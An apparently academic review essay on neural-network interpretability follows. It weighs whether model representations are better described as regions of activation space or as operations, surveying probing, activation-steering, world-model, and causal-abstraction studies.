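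Beckmann and Queloz's example of a principle is the circuit for modular addition. A small transformer trained on sums modulo 113 first memorised the training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Experiments that disabled either the circuit or everything else showed that the circuit had formed gradually before accuracy rose, while memorised answers still interfered with it. This is good evidence that an operation replaced the memorised answers in that network.

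Large models can split an operation across several mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a pathway that puts the sum near 92 with others that work out its final digits. Together the pathways add the numbers, though none of them does so alone. Beckmann and Queloz call these parallel mechanisms, and they make it harder to locate mistakes about operations. In research they cite on logical arguments, one circuit handled the form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to plausibility outweighed its output. The model has the right operation, with another process interfering, if the vehicle is the circuit, but it has the wrong operation if the vehicle is the whole map from premises to verdict.

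### Answer basins

Researchers often describe a direction as representing correctness, safety or bias because a probe along it predicts those labels. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that many such directions instead track the probability the model assigns to an answer. An answer basin is the set of all continuations that give the same answer, and its mass is their total probability. If a model's solutions to 7 × 8 end in 56 with probability 0.7, in 54 with 0.2 and in 63 with 0.1, those are the masses of the three basins. Models that do well on a test usually give correct answers more mass, so a probe could predict correctness by measuring mass.

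To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of correct and wrong answers. The model assigned more probability to the correct answer in the aligned condition and to the wrong answer in the conflict condition. The labels were accurate in both conditions. They tested four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on science questions, social bias and safety, and compared the probes with a baseline that ranks answers by the average log-probability of their tokens. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the aligned probes picked the right answer more often than the baseline, and the conflict probes picked it less often.

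Other probes learned only from pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the target. They still picked out correct answers to four-choice science questions, where guessing would score 25%:

| Model | Baseline | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.4% | 83.3% |

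This is strong evidence that a probe can pass a test of correctness without learning any contrast between correct and wrong answers. The margin over the baseline is harder to interpret because the baseline scores the text of each answer, while the probes learned from the model's preferences between option letters, which may measure the model's choice better.

The effect was smaller for written-out solutions to maths problems. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the aligned probe selected a correct solution for 78.72% of 188 questions and the conflict probe for 70.74%. The drop isn't a reversal, although a solution picked at random would often be correct too.

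Yu and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 4B on the bias and safety questions. They averaged the differences between correct and wrong answers on questions where the model already preferred the correct one, then added the resulting vector on new questions. On these two datasets, the vector strengthened the model's existing preferences, raising the preferred answer more than the other even when the preferred answer was wrong.

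The probing results are also consistent with a state that represents correctness but sometimes misrepresents it. When the model is wrong about a question, such a state should be strong for the wrong answer, which is also the answer the model finds probable, so it would give the same readings as a state that represents only the model's own preference. The conflict condition consists of such questions, and the model may lack the information needed to recognise the correct answers. The results therefore undermine the inference from a successful probe to a concept of correctness more than they establish what the direction represents. They also concern judgements about answers, so they don't directly affect claims about directions for dogs or bridges.

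### Steering and the state a model computes from

A steered model may give the intended answer for a reason unrelated to the state the researchers wanted to change. Suppose an edit changes the model's internal state for the light switch from on to off. The model should then answer "on" if the next command is "toggle" and "off" if it is "leave". An edit that only favours the word "off" would give the wrong answer after "toggle".

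Shih, Winnicki and Darve ran a test of this kind in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to follow sequences of moves in two eight-state systems and write down the state after every move. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the activation at the token for this bit, left the written token alone, and checked whether the next hidden bit followed from the edited state or the original.

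| Test | Quaternion system | Dihedral system |
|---|---|---|
| Next bit follows the edited state | 80% | 91% |
| Same, after a random edit of equal dimension | about 2% | about 2% |
| Advantage of the actual next move over a different move | 57 points | 68 points |

A further control used an activation from another sequence, where a different bit had followed. The model applied the current move in 80% and 90% of cases instead of copying that bit. The main result also held in Mistral 7B, at 93% and 94%. Models trained only on final answers stayed at chance.

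The edit needed only one or two of the activation's 3,584 dimensions, so the hidden bit has a well-defined location. Later operations update the value at that location by the right rule, which shows that it holds the hidden bit. This evidence meets the use condition on content more fully than a probe or an ordinary steering result does. It doesn't settle what the bit is about, since anything with two values and the same update rule would pass the test.

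Shih and colleagues then examined function vectors, which make a model perform a task without being given examples of it. In the quaternion system, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace they had used to edit the hidden bit. Two edits with similar effects on the answer were therefore quite different at the point in the network where they were made.

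They also tested ordinary word tasks with 64 prompts per model, each in one version with correct examples and one with shuffled answers. The table shows how far each change to the final token of the shuffled version moved the model toward the right answer. A score of 1 is the effect of copying the activations from the correct version at every remaining layer.

| Change to the final token | Qwen2.5 7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish |
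|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct version's activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add it at the size of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add another task's vector at full strength | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Add a random vector at full strength | 0.175 | −0.316 |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so the effect there is weak evidence of a representation of the past tense. In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked. Subtracting the vector a few layers later removed its task-specific effect in both models, so the edit did not quickly set up a task state that would last without it.

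These results concern one task and one layer per model, which the researchers had chosen because steering worked well there. They added the vectors after blocks 7 and 8 but built them from attention heads in later layers, so the model's own activation may not yet carry the task where they added the vectors. Hendel and colleagues recovered most of a model's accuracy by copying a single activation, but they took it from a middle layer. The study shows that steering can succeed without recreating the model's normal activation at the same site, but it does not establish whether the model forms a usable task state in a later layer.

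## Experiments that would favour one account

Once an experiment is over, a defender of either account can usually redescribe the results in the preferred terms. The accounts compete only if their defenders commit themselves beforehand. A defender of locations has to name a site and a simple region there, fit the region to some inputs and then leave it alone. A defender of operations has to do the same with a map. The defenders should then expect different results from four tests:

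| Test | Expected on the location account | Expected on the operation account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find states that lie close together but respond differently to the next input | a boundary fitted to other states runs between them | no single boundary works for every next input | proposed here, though edits by Shih and colleagues come close |
| Find states that lie far apart but respond alike | they have different contents, or share a simple region | they have the same content, wherever they lie | published for a model's outputs; adding distances is proposed here |
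| Fit operations to some items, apply them to others, then chain them | the usual place of the end result predicts at least as well as the maps | the maps predict better, even in sequence | published by Yang; the comparison with places is proposed here |
| Translate states from one network to another | matching places is enough | matching operations works even where places match badly | published for places; matching operations is proposed here |

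### Distance and response

Suppose a network's state is a pair of numbers. The first stores the room, and the sign of the second stores whether the light is on. The states (5, 0.1) and (5, −0.1) are only 0.2 apart, but the network gives different answers about the light. The states (5, 0.1) and (−5, 0.1) are 10 apart, but it gives the same answer for both. Distance is therefore a poor guide to content, but a boundary where the second number is zero correctly separates the states with the light on from those with it off. Close states with different responses are evidence against the region account only if no simple boundary separates them, or if the boundary has to move whenever the next input changes.

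In a transformer, the experimenter also has to copy one activation into the other text. Otherwise the keys and values stored for earlier tokens could cause the difference.

Shih and colleagues changed a hidden bit in a model's state and varied the next move. The bit had a compact location in both systems they studied, but the operation that updated it did not always have one. In the quaternion system, disabling a single attention link in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect of changing the bit. In the dihedral system, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and a route of four links accounted for about 69%.

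### Routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models treat different routes to the same state as equivalent. They took the idea from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which groups histories by their possible continuations. Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are valid after only one of them.

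Checking only the next token can miss serious failures. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a model that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of states, because hardly any columns would be full.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Some models learned from shortest routes for real taxi journeys, some from shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and some from random routes. Each state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

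| Measure | Shortest routes | Changed lengths | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of a model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes. There is no real distinction between two routes to the same state, so a pair scores 1 for compression if the model treats both routes alike and 0 otherwise. A turn counts as allowed if its probability is above 1%, so a small shift in probability near that threshold can change the score from 1 to 0.

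The failures also affected the routes the models produced. Vafa and colleagues forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% without detours to 66% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and to 6% with a 10% chance. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 51% of the time when the chance was 75%.

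They also reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied. For the random-route model, the map needed streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain the result.

A probe found the current intersection in over 90% of cases, yet the models often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same state. This is good evidence that a model's location can be readable from its activations even when the model doesn't treat equivalent routes alike. But the compression and distinction tests use only outputs, so they don't show where the activations for equivalent routes lie. Measuring the distances between those activations would let the experiment test the two accounts against each other. If the activations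 for routes that a model treated alike were scattered, with those for other routes between them, simple regions would describe the model's states badly.

Training data also affected the results in Othello. A model trained on synthetic games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved all of them but had a compression precision of only 0.21. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

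Later results from Shih and colleagues suggest that training a model to write down every state can give the model a state that it keeps using. In the dihedral system, the model followed an edited state in about 86% of cases at each of the next three steps.

### Chaining and translating

Yang's study of Qwen3-4B is the published design for fitting and chaining operations, but its maps failed when applied in sequence. For Yang to call a map a reusable operation that the model uses, interventions at the site must change the model's answer, and the maps must reproduce the model's own activations, including after several steps.

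Commands such as "swap the contents of these two boxes" would be more informative than commands to fill or empty a container, because the result of a swap depends on what was there before. The experiment should compare affine maps with a simple location model that predicts the average activation for the resulting contents. If the maps predicted activations more accurately for new boxes after two swaps, the result would favour the transformation account. Yang's results with small transformers trained on swaps give some reason to doubt that affine maps would succeed.

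The earlier light-switch codes also illustrate translation between networks. One network uses +1 for on and −1 for off, and the other uses 0 for on and 1 for off. An experimenter can match places in the two activation spaces by giving both networks the same inputs and fitting a translation T to the pairs of activations, which gives T(x) = (1 − x)/2.

Matching operations requires no paired states. "Toggle" is x → −x in the first network and x → 1 − x in the second, so toggling before the translation should give the same result as toggling after it:

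T(−x) = 1 − T(x).

Two translations between the networks' states, (1 − x)/2 and (1 + x)/2, meet this condition, so "toggle" alone does not show which state is on. "Set on" puts the first network in state +1 and the second in state 0, so T(1) must be 0, which is true only of (1 − x)/2. The experimenter still has to know which commands correspond, so this method also requires some content to be matched beforehand.

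A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of examples and the same class of translations. The experimenter would put the translated states into the second network and check its responses to commands not used in the fitting. The networks must also come from separate training runs, because both methods should succeed if the second network is just an invertible recoding of the first. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a causal description of a network carries over to such a recoding.

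### Causal abstraction as a standard of fit

Each of these tests needs a standard for when a network fits a theory. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose causal abstraction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). On their account, a network implements an algorithm if one can recode its activations and group the resulting variables so that interventions on the groups have the same results as matching interventions on the algorithm. The recoding must come from a suitable class, such as rotations.

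In one example task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm can check the first pair, check the second pair and compare the results. Suppose both pairs match in one input, so the answer is "yes", but the first pair doesn't match in another input. The experimenter takes the part of the network's activation that supposedly stores the result for the first pair and copies its value from the second input into the first. Making the same replacement in the algorithm changes its answer to "no", so the network's answer should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

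Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on this task, no groups of individual units matched the algorithm, but groups of coordinates did after a rotation. This finding fits the location account because each intermediate result corresponds to a direction or subspace.

Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that suits the operation account better. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair of objects matches. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂, so changing D₁ alone doesn't affect the answer. Imitating the algorithm with its first result set to "no match" requires changing D₁ and also making D₂ check whether the second pair differs. They conclude that the vehicle for "the first pair matches" can't be a set of points in this circuit and has to be thought of in terms of operations on the circuit.

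This argument does support operations as vehicles, but it differs from the "toggle" case because the experimenter performs these operations on the circuit, whereas a network performs "toggle" on its own state. One could also deny that the circuit implements the algorithm at all, a question that Geiger and colleagues raise.

### When almost any theory fits

The main obstacle is the choice of recoding. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with arbitrary invertible recodings, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

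1. One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets a flexible recoding identify the input from its activation. After a replacement, the recoding can map the mixed result to an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The recoding then performs the computation that the theory attributes to the network.

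The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. On the task with two pairs, flexible recodings of an untrained network reached over 80% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on texts that introduce two people, say Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The right next word is "Juana", which the algorithm finds from the order of the names. Recodings of untrained models reached 100% accuracy. The two smallest models never learned the task, but recodings could still make them fit the algorithm.

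A suitable recoding may exist but be hard to learn. For an algorithm that copies the first object, accuracy stayed near 50%, even though a recoding trained on only 1,000 examples fitted more than 99% of them.

A flexible recoding could gather scattered states into one convex region, or turn a complicated operation into a simple one, so a perfect fit after such a recoding would favour neither account.

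### Simple maps and new cases

One reply is to allow only linear recodings. In the largest Pythia model Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear recoding fitted the algorithm better as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear recoding fitted almost perfectly throughout, even before training. The linear result looks more like a measurement of the model, but they could not formally justify preferring it. The restriction assumes that the network stores the relevant content in a linear subspace. A network that stored positions on concentric spheres would fail the test even if it used that code perfectly.

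Linear maps can mislead as well. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes recodings that combine a direction that only records something about the input with an unrelated direction that affects the output. Suppose an activation is a pair (g, n). The number g is −2 after "man" and 2 after "woman", but nothing later in the network uses it. The number n makes the next verb "is" if negative and "are" if positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1), so the network continues both with "is".

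Suppose a researcher assumes that the sum g + n stores gender. Copying its value from the second sentence into the first moves (−2, −1) along the diagonal to (0, 1), and the verb becomes "are". Gender then seems to control the verb, although the network never uses g. The unaltered sentence about the woman shows the mistake here, because it still leads to "is". The 2026 paper reports that a standard search method found such features with linear maps in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

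Another reply is to require that the recoding work on new cases. In the Pythia experiments, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, they could no longer find a recoding that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the nonlinear recoding still fitted perfectly and the linear one fitted fairly well. This test distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not, without assuming that the model's code is linear. The result comes from one task in one family of models, but it suggests that the choice of held-out cases matters at least as much as the choice of recoding.

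### Two models with two parameters each

Held-out cases also allow a direct comparison of the region and transformation accounts, if neither has more freedom to fit the data. In an invented example, two networks whose states are single numbers receive the command "toggle". The first reverses the sign of its state and keeps the size, so 1.5 becomes −1.5. The second goes to −1 from any positive number and to +1 from any negative one.

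The location model has two adjustable numbers, a place for on and a place for off. It assigns the starting state to the nearer place and predicts the other one. The operation model is the affine map x → wx + b, which also has two. The experimenter fits both models to the results of toggling from −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, by minimising the squared error. The places are +1 and −1 for both networks. The map is x → −x for the first network and x → −0.8x for the second. The experimenter then tests both models on new starting states:

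| Network | Start | True result | Location model | Operation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the size | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| keeps the size | 2 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| resets the size | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| resets the size | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |

For the first network, the average error is 0.5 for locations and 0 for the operation. For the second, it is 0 for locations and 0.4 for the operation. A later layer that used only the sign would give the same answers in both networks, so their outputs may not be enough to tell which description is better.

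The result also depends on the number of parameters. With four places instead of two, the location model could predict −1.5 from 2 in the first network, which halves its error there. Adding an x³ term to the operation model would let it match all four training results from the second network exactly, but its prediction from 2 would then worsen to +1. Neither change in accuracy gives much evidence about which kind of model is better.

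Counting parameters is only a rough way to equalise flexibility. The function sin(ωx) has a single adjustable number, ω, yet its sign can match any pattern of "yes" and "no" on suitably chosen points. Research on probes faced the same difficulty, and one proposal was to measure description length, roughly the number of bits needed to state a model and correct its errors. Sutter and colleagues point out that this research never settled how to weigh accuracy against complexity. A result would be more convincing if the same account won under several reasonable measures.

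### What these tests cannot settle

Regions and transformations sometimes correspond exactly. For example, once a starting point is fixed, each of the twelve hour positions on a clock corresponds to one rotation of the hour hand. A model with twelve positions and a model with twelve rotations make the same predictions with the same number of parameters, so held-out scores can't distinguish them. Studying the network's mechanism may not distinguish them either, because a network can represent both positions and rotations as angles and add them.

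*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* notes that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions may not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To find out, one has to assign separate parts of the network to separate variables and test that assignment.

The operation account has a further difficulty because it defines sameness by effects. Glukhov (2026) argues in *Position* that finite testing can refute the claim that two trained systems compute the same function but can't establish it, since they may differ on the next input. The same is true of two maps inside a network. Testing can still provide an estimate of how often they differ. If two maps agree on 3,000 randomly chosen texts, one can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one in a thousand texts of the same kind. They may still disagree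 on a rare input that somebody has chosen deliberately.

Glukhov recommends stating which differences count before comparing two systems. Yao and colleagues ask the same of claims about directions and distances, so both accounts need a stated standard for what counts as the same.

The better account may also vary from word to word. "Piano" probably contributes much the same thing to most texts, so a few regions might predict its effects on new texts well. "Not" reverses whatever it applies to, so a single transformation might replace a long list of regions. If so, when region-based and transformation-based models have equal numbers of parameters, the region-based models should predict better for most concrete nouns, and the transformation-based models for words such as "not". To test this, researchers would have to use the same layers for both kinds of word and account for the extra training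 a network gets on function words, which are much more common.

They would also have to classify words by their use in a sentence. "Stone" is a noun, but a stone lion is not a lion, so in that phrase it works more like "fake" than like "piano".
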